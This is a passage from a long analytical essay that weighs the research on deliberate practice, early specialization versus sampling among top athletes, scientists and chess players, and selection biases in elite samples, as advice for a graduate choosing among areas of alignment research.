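The estimates also varied with how studies measured practice and performance. Practice explained 20% of the variance in studies that interviewed people about their past, but only 5% in studies where people or computers kept a log. It explained 26% when researchers compared groups such as amateurs and professionals, and 8% when they used standardized objective scores. Faulty memory and the choice of groups may have inflated some of the larger figures, although the studies that kept logs could also differ from the rest in other ways.

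### Ericsson's reply

Ericsson's main objection was that most of these studies had not measured deliberate practice. By the criteria he set out with Harwell, a qualified teacher has to train the learner individually and explain a goal that the learner can picture. The learner then needs an exercise that gives immediate feedback, and the chance to try repeatedly and improve. Practice that people design for themselves counts as "purposeful", and simply doing the activity, or one's job, counts as "naive". Most of a professional's work is therefore not deliberate practice, even if she does it for decades.

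In an earlier commentary on the sports studies, Ericsson (2016) complained that his critics had left out two results in which coach-led individual training correlated at 0.87 and 0.92 with whether athletes competed at national or international level. Both results came from comparing groups, the method that also gave the largest figures in the 2014 analysis.

Ericsson and Harwell went back to the 88 studies and kept the 14 that met their criteria for deliberate or purposeful practice. In these, practice explained 29% of the variance, and 61% after they corrected for measurement error. The correction is large because people don't remember their practice hours accurately, and unreliable measures make a true correlation look smaller. To correct for this, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Ericsson and Harwell assumed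 a reliability of 0.6 for practice and 0.8 for performance:

0.54 / √(0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.78, and 0.78² ≈ 0.61

Hambrick and colleagues point out that Ericsson had earlier put the reliability of practice estimates at 0.7 to 0.8. With 0.8 for both measures, the same data give about 46%. So in these 14 studies, whether practice explains most of the differences between people depends on how well we assume they remember their practice.

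Hambrick and colleagues also accuse Ericsson of changing his definition. In 2014 he rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including some of his own, for not meeting his criteria, though he had previously cited some of them as evidence for deliberate practice. He once described a study of chess players as the most compelling evidence for it, and later reclassified their practice as purposeful rather than deliberate. This criticism is serious because nobody can test a theory if its author decides afterwards which studies count. Harwell and Southwick defend Ericsson on a different point, arguing that his claims never required practice to explain most of the variance. That is hard to reconcile with the 1993 statement that practice largely accounts for differences in performance.

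There is little support for the claim that practice works better when a teacher designs it. In Ericsson and Harwell's own data, the correlation with performance was 0.56 for deliberate practice and 0.51 for purposeful practice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the study of violinists and found that teacher-designed practice explained no more of the variance in performance than practice alone did. They also failed to replicate the core finding that accumulated hours matched each level of skill. Practice explained 26% of the variance in the new study, compared with 48% in the original, according to Inside the Arts' *Revisiting Deliberate Practice* (2019).

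This dispute is about differences between people, and both sides accept that training makes individuals better. In an early experiment by Ericsson and a colleague, a college student who could at first remember 7 random digits, a typical number, could remember 79 after more than 200 hours of practice. If everyone in a class doubled their practice, they might all improve a great deal while their ranking stayed the same. The graduate should expect programming practice to make her a better programmer, even if she can infer little from it about whether she will be better than her colleagues.

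### Reliable answers without practised intuition

People can also reach reliable answers without skilled intuition. Kahneman and Klein describe a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. About half the students at universities such as Harvard and Princeton gave that answer, but the total would then be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, and anyone who checks it can be certain of it without having practised on similar puzzles.

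Formulas can help when cues are too weak for people to use well. In one analysis of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, statistical methods beat human judges in 63, tied with them in 65 and lost in 8. Kahneman and Klein attribute this partly to the formulas' consistency, since people often judge the same case differently on different days. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed the effect of consistency by asking 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from their scores on a personality test and building a formula from each clinician's judgments. When he applied the formulas to new patients, they were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. He built the formulas without feedback on outcomes, which he needed only to check their accuracy.

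A formula does not correct misleading data. A personnel manager who has never hired a low scorer could fit a statistical model to her records, but the model would also have no data on how low scorers perform in the job. Kahneman and Klein say that a useful algorithm needs a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases, and conditions that are unlikely to change soon. A new research field may lack all three.

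Experiments can fill such gaps, as the waiter's test of his guesses would, and people can also learn from experiments others have run. Larrick and Feiler point out that medical students start with the results of thousands of past studies and then refine their knowledge by seeing patients. But shared knowledge is only as reliable as the tests behind it. Doctors practised bloodletting for centuries, with plenty of experience and their colleagues' agreement.

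Premise 1 is therefore roughly right about intuition but too strong about expertise in general. People are unlikely to develop reliable hunches through practice unless the environment has valid cues and gives good feedback on them. Without those conditions, they can still do reliable work if they can check their answers, use a sound model or run an experiment. If the graduate enters an area with poor feedback, she shouldn't expect five years of experience alone to make her hunches trustworthy.

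## Sampling and late specialization among top performers

Premise 2 of the argument about careers, that breadth beats early depth in wicked learning environments, relies heavily on research about top performers. Most of that research is about athletes, partly because many people train in sport for years and their results are recorded.

### Côté's model of athletes' development

The sport scientist Jean Côté and his colleagues developed the best-known account of sampling, the Developmental Model of Sport Participation. *To Sample or to Specialize?* (Côté, Lidor and Hackfort, 2009) describes two kinds of childhood that can lead to elite sport. Children who sample play various sports and do a lot of "deliberate play", meaning informal games, such as street hockey, played for fun under their own rules. Children who specialize early focus on performance in a single sport from as young as six or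 seven, with a lot of deliberate practice and little play. In the model, children sample from about age 6 to 12, then narrow to fewer sports and commit fully to one at around 16.

Côté and colleagues claim only that sampling "does not hinder" elite performance in sports where people peak after they have finished growing. They cite studies of elite rowers, tennis players and ice hockey players, most of whom had sampled. They make an exception for women's gymnastics and women's figure skating, where athletes usually peak in their teens and early specialization strongly predicts success. So in their model, the case for specializing early depends on the age at which people peak, not on the quality of their feedback.

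Côté and Vierimaa (2014), in *The developmental model of sport participation*, rated the evidence for this claim as high in quality, but wrote that people should see sampling as a foundation for development rather than a predictor of who becomes an expert. Much of their case concerns children who never reach elite level, because early specializers enjoy sport less and have more injuries, burnout and dropout. Elite athletes who specialize early may also have shorter careers. In one study of Russian swimmers, those who began specialized training at 12 or 13 stayed on the national team longer than those who began at 9 or 10.

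Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2023), in *Participation patterns in talent development in youth sports*, object that Côté set the ages for his stages by judgment rather than from data. Because definitions of early specialization vary so much, they prefer to measure each part of an athlete's history separately, such as the age she started her main sport and how much she practised it and other sports.

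### World-class and national-class athletes

*What Makes a Champion?* (Güllich, Macnamara and Hambrick, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 477 effect sizes from 51 study reports on 6,096 athletes, including 772 of the world's top performers. Adult world-class athletes had practised other sports more in childhood and adolescence than national-class athletes had. They had also started their main sport later, practised it less and progressed more slowly at first. Among youth athletes the pattern was reversed, and the better ones had started earlier and concentrated more on one sport.

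In its summary of the study, the Association for Psychological Science contrasts the gymnast Nadia Comăneci, who trained for hours a day from age 7 and won three Olympic gold medals at 14, with Roger Federer, who played many sports before he settled on tennis. Comăneci's path was rarer among adult champions, and Côté treats gymnastics as one of the exceptions.

*Predictors of Junior Versus Senior Elite Performance are Opposite* (Barth, Güllich and colleagues, 2022) extended the same researchers' earlier analysis to 71 reports and 9,241 athletes. Adults counted as world class if they had won a medal or finished in the top ten at a major international championship, and as national class if they belonged to a national squad, had finished in the top ten at national championships or played in their country's highest league. The table gives the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two groups'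 averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. A positive number means the better athletes were older or had practised more.

| | Better and weaker juniors | World-class and national-class adults |
|---|---|---|
| Age at starting the main sport | −0.33 | 0.41 |
| Age at reaching milestones, such as a first national championship | −0.49 | 0.42 |
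| Coach-led practice in the main sport | 0.61 | −0.23 |
| Coach-led practice in other sports | −0.23 | 0.50 |

The two groups still overlap a lot. If practice follows a bell curve in both, a d of 0.50 means that a randomly chosen world-class athlete had practised other sports more than a randomly chosen national-class athlete about 64% of the time. The national-class athlete had practised the main sport more in about 56% of such pairs.

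World-class athletes had still practised their main sport a great deal. At lower levels, from local up to national, the better adults had practised their main sport more than the weaker ones (d = 0.47), and the relationship turned slightly negative only near the very top. The graduate choosing among areas of alignment research might care more about the comparison at lower levels, since she needs to become good before she can become one of the best in the world.

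Informal play made little difference at any level, which counts against Côté's emphasis on it. Most of the athletes reported their histories in questionnaires, often many years later. Barth and colleagues say these designs do not support causal conclusions, but add that studies with matched pairs of athletes gave consistent results.

### How few successful juniors become successful adults

Güllich and colleagues begin their larger review, published in *Science* in December 2025, by asking whether the best young performers and the best adults are the same people. Prospective studies follow successful juniors forward and may miss juniors who would have succeeded but gave up the sport. Retrospective studies look back at the junior records of successful adults, so they leave out everyone who quit. It helps to combine the two designs because they have opposite weaknesses.

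In the prospective studies, 82% of athletes who had competed internationally as juniors never did so as adults. In the retrospective studies, 72% of international adult athletes had not competed at that level as juniors. Let p be the share of successful juniors who later succeed as adults, and r the share of successful adults who had succeeded as juniors. Güllich and colleagues estimate the overlap between the two groups as

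overlap = p / (1 + ((1 − r) / r) × p)

With p = 0.18 and r = 0.28, this gives

0.18 / (1 + (0.72 / 0.28) × 0.18) ≈ 0.123

For example, out of 1,000 international juniors, 180 reach international level as adults. Those 180 make up 28% of the successful adults, so there are about 643 successful adults. In total, 1,000 + 643 − 180 = 1,463 people succeeded as juniors, adults or both, and the 180 who did both are 12.3% of them. The review gives 13%, probably because it was calculated from unrounded percentages, and describes successful juniors and successful adults as nearly 90% different people.

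The 90% figure sounds more dramatic than it should, because the overlap could never have been close to 100%. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2023) explain in *Quantifying the Extent to Which Successful Juniors and Successful Seniors are Two Disparate Populations* that sports hold junior championships every year or two in several age groups, while adults may compete for ten years or more. Former finalists from as many as 30 junior championships may therefore compete for places at one adult championship, and most of them cannot get one.

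The same problem is worse when the two groups differ in size by definition. The *Science* review reports that the top 1% of children on cognitive tests and the top 5% of earners in their mid-thirties are 99% different people. But even if every one of those children had become a top earner, they would have made up only a fifth of the top earners, and the formula would have given a difference of 80%.

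Junior performance also predicts adult performance better when the juniors are older. In the 2023 study, the overlap was 3.9% between international-level adults and international-level juniors two age categories below the oldest. It was 32.0% between national-level adults and national-level juniors in the oldest category (ages 17 to 19 in most sports). Another meta-analysis, *Quantifying the Extent to Which Junior Performance Predicts Senior Performance in Olympic Sports*, found an average correlation of 0.15 between junior and adult performance. The correlation was 0.22 for the oldest juniors and slightly below zero for the youngest.

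Early results therefore predict little among young athletes, but they predict more as athletes approach adulthood. They are also useful for comparing successful juniors with everyone else, because successful juniors have about 49 times higher odds of reaching international level as adults.

### Scientists, chess players and composers

The *Science* review extends the comparison beyond sport, but much of its detailed evidence on practice comes from athletes, and each other field contributes only a few comparisons.

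Güllich and colleagues compared 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry with 1,595 nominees who never won. They followed each group's citation ranking over the 28 years before the prize or nomination, and found that the future laureates had ranked lower than the nominees early on. The data come from *Why it has become more difficult to predict Nobel Prize winners* (Gingras and Wallace, 2008), which concluded that identifying future winners from citations had become nearly impossible as science grew. Gingras and Wallace also noticed that, in physics, citation counts favoured certain topics more than the prize committees did. A future laureate in a less-cited specialty could therefore look like a slow starter even if her work was already excellent.

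A second comparison found that 45 German Nobel laureates were less likely to have held a scholarship as students than 307 winners of Germany's highest national science award. The laureates also took longer to become full professors and had more experience in other disciplines and professions. A third comparison found that 510 laureates had done more outside science, in other professions and in hobbies such as music, art and crafts, than 2,900 scientists honoured by the Royal Society or the US National Academy of Sciences. But a hobby is different from a year in another research field, so the evidence on hobbies is little help in deciding whether the graduate should spend one that way.

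The chess comparison covers players who ranked in the world's top three at some point from 2015 to 2024 and players whose best rank was fourth to tenth. The top-three players averaged 62 Elo points less than the others at age 14 but 48 points more at their peaks. Under the standard Elo formula, a typical top-three player would have scored about 0.41 points per game against a typical player from the other group when both were 14, and about 0.57 when both were at their peaks.

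There were only 15 players in the top group and 9 in the other. If one of the nine had been a prodigy rated 300 points above the rest at 14, he alone would have raised his group's average by 33 points. The review gives the chess players' slower early progress an effect size of 0.56. With groups this small, the standard error is about

√(1/15 + 1/9 + 0.56² / (2 × 24)) ≈ 0.43

so a 95% interval would run from roughly −0.3 to 1.4. These 24 people are almost everyone who reached the top ten in that period, so the difference between them is real. But it is weak evidence of a general rule about how great players develop.

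The psychologist Dean Simonton studied 911 operas by 59 renowned composers. He measured an opera's success by its performances at ten major houses in the twentieth century, its recordings and its place in reference books. Operas tended to do better when the composer had written more works of all kinds, and worse when the composer had already written many operas in the same genre. This study may be the closest to the graduate's situation, because it covers what adults did during their careers. But it compares only works by famous opera composers, so it doesn't show whether an unknown composer should have started with symphonies.

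The review pools the results in each field as follows.

| | More practice in other disciplines (d) | Slower early progress (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Athletics | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Science | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Music | 0.39 | No data |
| Chess | No data | 0.56 |

Güllich and colleagues point out that all the effects go in the same direction and that the differences between fields are not statistically significant. They suggest that widespread, possibly universal, principles are at work. This agreement is less impressive than it looks because "practice in other disciplines" means different things in different fields: coached training for athletes, hobbies and earlier jobs for scientists, and compositions in other genres for composers. Small samples also make it hard to detect real differences between fields. Rutgers' *What Happens to Early Youth Sport Stars?* warns that a negative correlation among elite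 performers does not show that early success holds anyone back, so some readers may infer more than the review can support.

### Three possible explanations

Güllich and colleagues offer three hypotheses for future research on why practice in several disciplines might help. All three could be true, but each would give the graduate a different reason to sample and a different idea of how to do it.

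The search-and-match hypothesis, which comes from labour economics, holds that people who try several disciplines have a better chance of finding one that suits their talents and preferences. A child can't know whether rowing suits her until she has tried it. On this view, Barth and colleagues note, the few champions who specialized early were either talented at several sports or lucky with their first one.

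If this is what makes sampling work, the graduate benefits only from trials that could change her choice. She should try areas that she can't judge from outside, and do the actual work, since she wouldn't learn from a reading group on interpretability whether she enjoys months of experiments. She would probably learn more about her preferences by trying both theory and governance than by trying two similar kinds of evaluation. Once another trial is unlikely to change her mind, more sampling only takes up her time. On this hypothesis, a researcher who tried three areas and went back to the first would do no better than one who had stayed there.

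According to the enhanced-learning-capital hypothesis, varied tasks and teaching methods could help people think more flexibly, adapt to new ways of learning and discover which ways suit them. They would then learn faster in whatever discipline they chose. Several studies of athletes fit this idea. Practice in other sports had no direct effect on performance in the main sport, but athletes who had practiced other sports went on to improve more for each hour of main-sport practice. The improvement came mainly from learning skills better, not from physical development. It made no difference how closely the other sports resembled the main one.

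For the graduate, this hypothesis favours areas where people learn in different ways, such as proving theorems and running experiments. It also predicts that she would fall behind specialists at first and overtake some of them later, perhaps after her five years are over. This could be a problem if employers judge her on what she has produced by then. It is unclear whether adults would benefit similarly. The nine years that world-class athletes spent on other sports ended, on average, when they were 18. These studies don't show that spending six months in a second research area at 23 would make someone a better learner.

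The limited-risks hypothesis is that young people who practise several disciplines, and so spend less time on each, are less likely to burn out, injure themselves, give up too much of the rest of their lives, or get stuck with something they no longer enjoy. An alignment researcher has less reason to worry about overuse injuries than a tennis player, but she could still burn out or find that she dislikes the only area she knows. If the hypothesis is right, people who sample should be more likely to stay in the field, though those who stay may not do better work than specialists. The graduate could get much of the same protection by keeping her hours reasonable, or by learning a skill that several areas need, such as machine learning engineering. Five years of that might limit her risks as well as sampling would.

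These explanations are hard to separate using athletes' histories, because someone who played three sports may have found a better match, learned to learn and also avoided injury. Coached practice in other sports predicted adult success while informal play did not, which Barth and colleagues see as some support for the matching and learning explanations. A study of research careers could test the explanations by following people who try other areas and then return to their first one. If they later improve faster than colleagues who never left, a better match can't be the reason.

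The researchers' practical advice also differs from the graduate's plan to spend six months to a year in each of several areas. They suggest, for example, that a football coach whose players train four to six days a week encourage them to spend two sessions a week on another sport. In *Is talented youth nurtured the wrong way?*, a press release from his university, RPTU, Güllich recommends supporting young people in two or three disciplines, which may be as different as geography and philosophy. The nearest equivalent in research might be to spend most of each week on one area and a day on another. That would give the graduate less experience of the second area than a full-time stint, but it would not interrupt her progress in the first.

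### Sampling in kind environments

The popular version of the argument tells people to specialize early in kind environments and to sample in wicked ones. Most sports are fairly kind. A swimmer sees her time as soon as she touches the wall, and the pool at her next race will be the same length. If the rule were right, the best swimmers should have specialized early, yet world-class athletes had usually practised other sports more than the athletes just below them. Chess is at least as kind, and there too the future top-three players had progressed more slowly than their closest rivals. (The review has no data on what else the chess players practised, so chess is evidence about slow starts and not about sampling.)

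Comparisons between sports do not support the rule either. Barth and colleagues separated sports that measure performance in centimetres, grams or seconds, such as athletics and swimming, from games such as football and tennis. The measured sports have more exact feedback and more stable tasks, so the rule would predict a bigger advantage from starting early in them. Instead, world-class athletes in measured sports had started later than national-class ones (d = 0.65), while in games there was no difference (d = 0.00). The researchers tested several differences between types of sport and only this one was significant, so it may be a fluke.

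If breadth matters more where feedback is slower and less reliable, it should matter more in research science than in sport. The pooled effect of practice in other disciplines was 0.58 in science and 0.51 in sport. That gap is too small to mean much, particularly because the activities measured in the two fields were so different.

The age at which people peak may explain more than feedback does. Children in gymnastics and figure skating, Côté's exceptions, get exact scores but have little time before they must be at their best. Güllich and colleagues place the typical peak in music and most professions in middle age. By that standard, the graduate has time for a slow start, but she has to get hired long before she peaks. The athletes who did best in the short run had concentrated on a single sport.

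These studies therefore give premise 2 less support than their headline findings suggest. They offer some evidence that breadth goes with exceptional success, but much of it comes from environments with good feedback. They do not show that breadth becomes more useful as feedback gets worse. Under the search-and-match hypothesis, breadth could even become less useful, because people need accurate information from each trial to find a good match. A young swimmer who tries rowing can compare her times with other beginners'. But if the graduate tries an area of alignment research where nobody can tell good work from bad, she may choose it because her first project impressed people, and never learn that she would have done better elsewhere.

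## What studies of top performers can and cannot show

Most adult champions were not junior champions, but that alone does not show that an early lead is worth little or does harm. Fortune (2026), reporting on the *Science* review by Güllich and colleagues, told readers that they may have "a leg up on the child prodigies" who made them feel inadequate at school. Critics object that such conclusions don't account for how few early stars there are, and that the way researchers choose whom to compare could produce some of the pattern.

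### Why most champions were not junior stars

Imagine 100,000 young athletes, 1,000 of whom compete internationally as juniors. If 18% of these juniors go on to compete internationally as adults, the share in the prospective studies, they will supply 180 adult internationals. Güllich and colleagues pooled seven samples with 1.8 million athletes in all, in which an international junior's odds of success were 49 times those of everyone else. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so for the other 99,000 athletes

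odds = (0.18 / 0.82) / 49 ≈ 0.0045

which is a chance of about 0.45%. Roughly 440 of them will reach international level. So about 71% of the 620 adult internationals were never international juniors, even though each junior was about 40 times as likely to succeed as anyone else. The review's own figures fit this arithmetic. Fewer than 1% of athletes reach an international junior championship, and more than 70% of adult internationals come from the rest.

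The computer scientist Alex Dimakis accused the review of the base-rate fallacy, which means ignoring the sizes of the groups (quoted by the statistician Andrew Gelman in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of statistical fallacies*, 2026). He grants that the review acknowledges the early stars' better chances, but complains that it does so deep in the technical analysis and says too little about them in the abstract and conclusions.

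The review's calculations are sound, but some of its practical advice is open to this criticism. It states that early top performance "is not a sensible selection criterion" for elite programmes, because most future champions would be outside the selected group. In the example, a programme that gave its 1,000 places to the international juniors would get 180 adult internationals, compared with four or five if it chose at random from the other athletes.

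Güllich and colleagues suggest looking instead for young people with above-average results and considerable practice in both their main discipline and others. They would be a better choice than the international juniors only if more than 18% of them went on to succeed. Comparisons among adults who have already reached the top can't show whether that many would. But some of the juniors' advantage may come from coaching and funding they received because of their early results, so the odds ratio does not measure talent alone.

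By the same arithmetic, if the graduate's first interpretability project goes unusually well, she has no reason to discount it just because most eminent scientists started slowly.

### How selection can reverse a correlation

Dimakis also accused the review of falling for Berkson's paradox, in which the choice of sample alone makes two traits seem negatively related. Suppose actors need either great looks or great talent to succeed, and the two are unrelated in the population. Successful actors with ordinary looks must be very talented, while the best-looking ones need not be, so looks and talent will seem negatively related among successful actors. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* hints at the same problem by remarking that short players do pretty well in the NBA.

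The behavioural geneticist Michel Nivard made this argument with simulations. In a passage reproduced in *Selektions bias*, a post on the Danish blog Punditokraterne, he writes that early and adult performance are positively related in the population but negatively among the elite. He calls the negative slope "the mechanical consequence of selection".

Whether selection has this effect depends on the criteria for including people in the sample. For example, 1,000 people might each have an early score and an adult score of 1 (ordinary), 2 (good) or 3 (outstanding).

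| | Adult score 1 | Adult score 2 | Adult score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early score 1 | 500 | 100 | 20 |
| Early score 2 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Early score 3 | 20 | 40 | 80 |

The correlation between early and adult scores is 0.58. If a researcher studies only people with adult scores of 2 or 3, the correlation falls to 0.41. In that sample, the outstanding adults had an average early score of 2.43, compared with 1.75 for the good ones.

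Now suppose she studies only people whose two scores add up to at least 5. Her sample contains 80 people who were outstanding at both ages, 40 who were good early and outstanding later, and 40 who were outstanding early and good later. The outstanding adults had an average early score of 2.67, and the good adults all had an early score of 3. The correlation between early and later scores is now −0.33, even though she drew both samples from the same 1,000 people.

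A standard formula shows why selecting on adult results alone normally preserves the sign. Let r be the correlation in the whole population, and u the standard deviation of adult results in the sample divided by their standard deviation in the population. If the relationship is linear with even scatter, the correlation in the sample is

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Because u is always positive, the result has the same sign as r, but it gets closer to zero as the group gets narrower. If both measures follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.50 falls to about 0.23 among the top 10% of adults and 0.18 among the top 1%.

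*Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a 2026 preprint, extends the criticism to expertise research in general. It argues that selection alone can weaken or reverse a predictor among world-class adults, and can make a slightly helpful factor indistinguishable from a slightly harmful one. These patterns appeared in simulations and in records that followed chess players and athletes over time. Their strength depended heavily on who remained in the sample and how narrowly the researchers defined the elite.

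Chess databases had already given a simple example of how an elite sample can mislead. *Restricting range restricts conclusions* (Vaci, Gula and Bilalić, 2014) compared the records of the international chess federation, FIDE, with those of the German federation, each covering about 120,000 players. FIDE at first recorded only master-level players and later lowered its threshold, while the German federation recorded all its members. FIDE players typically entered the database at around age 10, already rated about 1900, and improved slowly until peaking at 39. German players entered as novices and improved much faster.

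Good players' fastest learning happened before anyone recorded it, so someone with only the FIDE data might conclude that they develop slowly. FIDE also has no record of people who gave up before they were good enough to enter. This cannot by itself explain why the future top-three players were behind their closest rivals at 14, since both groups were already playing at a high level.

Studies can also mislead by leaving out the very best performers. Kell and Wai (2019), in *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, argue that researchers often fail to find links between experts' traits and their skill because their samples lack people from the extreme top of the distribution. So there is good reason to study world-class performers, as the *Science* review does, but researchers also need to compare these performers' histories with those of a much wider range of people.

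### How the studies chose their groups

Barth and colleagues defined world-class and national-class athletes by what they achieved as adults, so by that definition the athletes resemble the sample that the researcher chose by adult scores alone. Readers of the newsletter Common Reader, discussing Nivard's argument in the comments, recommended almost exactly this design as the remedy, because a researcher who starts from elite adults and looks back does not select on early performance. Nivard's simulated elite depends on both early and adult performance, so it does not match the definitions in the athlete studies.

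Early performance could still affect who ends up in these samples. A federation may keep a former junior champion in its national squad partly because of her past results. An equally good athlete who started late may quit for lack of funding or a coach. The national-class group would then contain too many early starters. This matters less for world-class athletes, whose adult results are good enough to keep them in the sport however they began.

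In the example, selection would have to be fairly strong to reverse the link between early and adult performance. Even if 80 of the 100 people with an early score of 1 and an adult score of 2 dropped out, the outstanding adults would still have the better early record, by 2.43 to 2.13. But the real link in sport is much weaker, with an average correlation of 0.15 between junior and adult performance, so less selection would be enough to reverse it. Chance is unlikely to explain the athletes' results, because the comparison of their early careers covers 508 world-class and 420 national-class adults.

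The scientists look more like the sample chosen on both scores. A physicist might receive a Nobel nomination for one great discovery or for a reputation built over decades, and highly cited early work would help build that reputation. If some nominees were nominated partly because of early success, the laureates will look like slow starters by comparison. National science awards may also reward a long record of achievement.

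In chess, a place in the top ten depends only on a player's rating. Selecting players this way should leave a weak positive correlation, but among 24 players the observed correlation could easily be negative by chance.

Güllich and colleagues considered whether two statistical artefacts could explain their findings: restriction of range, meaning that elite performers differ little from each other, and regression to the mean, the tendency for extreme scores to be followed by less extreme ones. They argue that neither would explain why early and peak performance are negatively associated, or why several predictors correlate with performance in opposite directions among juniors and world-class adults.

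This is a good answer to the objections they discuss, because both artefacts normally leave a positive correlation positive. But it does not answer Nivard's argument, because the kind of selection he describes can make a positive correlation negative. The opposite predictors do not rule out this kind of selection either. The review reports that slower early progress, less practice in the main sport and more practice in other sports are closely correlated among athletes, so a selection effect that reversed one of them would probably reverse the others. The researchers do not appear to have published a later reply to the selection argument.

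Gelman softened his criticism after a commenter called it unfair. He accepts the descriptive results but still suspects that much of the evidence for "universal principles" comes from selection. That seems right. World-class athletes did practise other sports more than national-class athletes did, and a talent scout might find that useful, but it remains unclear whether the other sports made them better. Another reader of Common Reader suggests that starting late is a handicap, so late starters need more talent to reach the top.

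### From champions to ordinary careers

Even if selection explained none of the pattern, these studies would not address the graduate's question, which is what would make her a useful researcher whom someone will hire. They mostly compare the best in the world with people who are nearly as good, and according to the review, these two groups resemble each other more than they resemble everyone else.

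The Indian chess player Viswanathan Anand is one of the review's examples of a champion who seemed less remarkable when young. A commenter at Common Reader points out that Anand played for the Indian national team at 15 and became national champion at 16, world junior champion at 17 and a grandmaster at 18. He may have developed slowly for a world champion, but this would be a brilliant start for almost any other chess player.

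For adults below the elite level, the evidence favours concentrating on one discipline. Güllich and colleagues summarize 235 samples of these adults. The better performers had done better early and had practised their own discipline more, while practice in other disciplines made a negligible difference.

Breadth could make people more likely to reach the very top while making them slightly worse on average. Suppose specialists' eventual performance follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the performance of people who sampled first follows one with a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The second group varies more because some of them find an ideal match and others never catch up.

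| | Specialists | People who sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 3 (stars) | 0.13% | 0.38% |
| Score above 0 | 50% | 43% |

A study of stars would find that people who sampled were nearly three times as likely as specialists to become stars, even if specialists usually did better across the whole population. Both findings could be true at once, although nobody has shown that research careers follow these curves. In a field where they did, a funder hoping for a few breakthroughs might reasonably encourage sampling, while a graduate who needs a job within five years might prefer to specialize.

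Most of the detailed evidence on practice also concerns children and teenagers, who may benefit from sampling in ways that adults do not. The review cites one large study of adults' careers, covering 20,040 scientists, 4,377 film directors and 2,016 artists. Their "hot streaks", periods when they produced several high-impact works close together, tended to follow years of work in other disciplines, genres or styles. Because the study compares different periods in the same person's career, fixed differences in talent cannot easily explain the result. But it included only people with careers of at least ten years, and scientists also needed at least 20 papers, so it excluded anyone who explored for four years, produced little and left.

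None of these studies is an experiment. To learn whether sampling causes success, researchers would ideally assign some newcomers at random to try several areas and others to stay in one, then follow both groups for years. A more practical study would follow everyone who applies to a research fellowship, including those who are turned down or later leave the field, and record what they tried and what became of them. Separating the effects of sampling from people's reasons for sampling would still be hard, but the study would at least include the people for whom sampling went badly.

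### Successful researchers' stories

Advice based on successful people's lives has the same weakness in a more extreme form, because the sample is often one person. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was 26 when he spoke to 80,000 Hours. He had about four years' experience in the area and no graduate degree. Asked how he had achieved so much so early, he said it was "mostly luck" and that more people should give this answer.

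He had entered interpretability when it was exciting but tiny. He explained that people in a fast-growing field can quickly become some of its most experienced members, largely regardless of how good they are. He joined DeepMind expecting to work as an individual researcher, but took over the team after its leader unexpectedly stepped down a few months later.

Nanda also credits his habit of making and taking opportunities. He recommends getting to know people and saying yes to things that seem scary, as long as the downside is low. This may well be good advice, but his career cannot show how often it works. Some people probably said yes just as readily but joined research areas that never grew, and podcast hosts are less likely to interview them.

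He joked that "not wasting five years" on a PhD had helped him most. His career shows that someone can lead a research team without one, but it is weak evidence about the graduate's chances if she skips a PhD. The career guide mentioned earlier reports that the vast majority of research leads have one. That figure doesn't settle the question either, because it leaves out everyone who earned a PhD and never led any research.

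The graduate can't repeat his early start by choosing interpretability now, because hundreds of people contribute to it and a newcomer can no longer become one of its few experienced researchers within months. She would have to find an area that is tiny today and will grow, and she can't yet know which ones will.

The interview has somewhat better evidence about people who were not already successful. Nanda had mentored about 50 people in four years, and his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, thought seven were doing important work at frontier AI companies, with several others in government or regulatory roles. Nanda's mentees are not typical newcomers, and these counts leave out good work done elsewhere. But they give some idea of how often people reach such jobs, which can't be learned from his story alone. The graduate could ask him, or any other mentor, what happened to the rest.

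## Does breadth help when feedback is poor or a field changes fast?

Premise 2 is that breadth beats early depth in wicked learning environments. Even with perfect samples, studies of champions could not settle this, because they rarely compare how much breadth helps under good and bad feedback. The premise also comes more from Epstein than from Hogarth, who drew a different lesson from his own framework.

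### Epstein's case for breadth

Epstein thinks people generalize from the wrong examples, such as Tiger Woods and the Polgár sisters, who devoted themselves to golf and chess. According to WGBH's *The advantage of being a generalist* (2019), he considers both games exceptions because their rules are clear and their patterns repeat. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Epstein accepts that specialization works quite well in kind environments. He argues that varied training makes people better at applying their skills to situations they haven't seen.

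In its strongest form, the argument for breadth is that a specialist who has practised one method many times will do well as long as new problems resemble earlier ones. In a wicked environment they may not, and the specialist may not be able to tell from the feedback that the method no longer fits. Someone who knows several methods is more likely to notice that one fits badly, and has others to try. This person will look slow at first, but *Range* cites cognitive psychologists for the view that the most effective learning often looks like falling behind.

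A 1942 experiment by the psychologist Abraham Luchins shows the danger Epstein has in mind. Luchins gave people five problems about measuring water with jugs, all of which they could solve by the same method. He then gave them problems that also had a much simpler solution. *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier* (Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, 2019) reports that none of the people who had worked through the full set found the simpler solution, but that more than 60% of another group did after Luchins warned them to be careful. They overcame the habit of using the first method without any training in a second one.

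Variety also helps only if it provides what the learner is missing. A doctor could work in five emergency departments and still never learn which discharges were mistakes if none of the departments followed up with patients.

### Hogarth's remedy

Hogarth and his co-authors recommended creating kind environments, which means changing the feedback rather than the learner's background. In the passages Brooker quotes, they add that their framework helps locate the source of an error, which is the person in a kind environment but may be the task in a wicked one. Brooker's example is the Chernobyl nuclear accident. Anatoly Dyatlov, who supervised the test that led to it, later asked how the operators should have compensated for design errors they did not know about. Experience at several other kinds of power plant would not have revealed those errors, but a report on the reactor's flaws could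 have.

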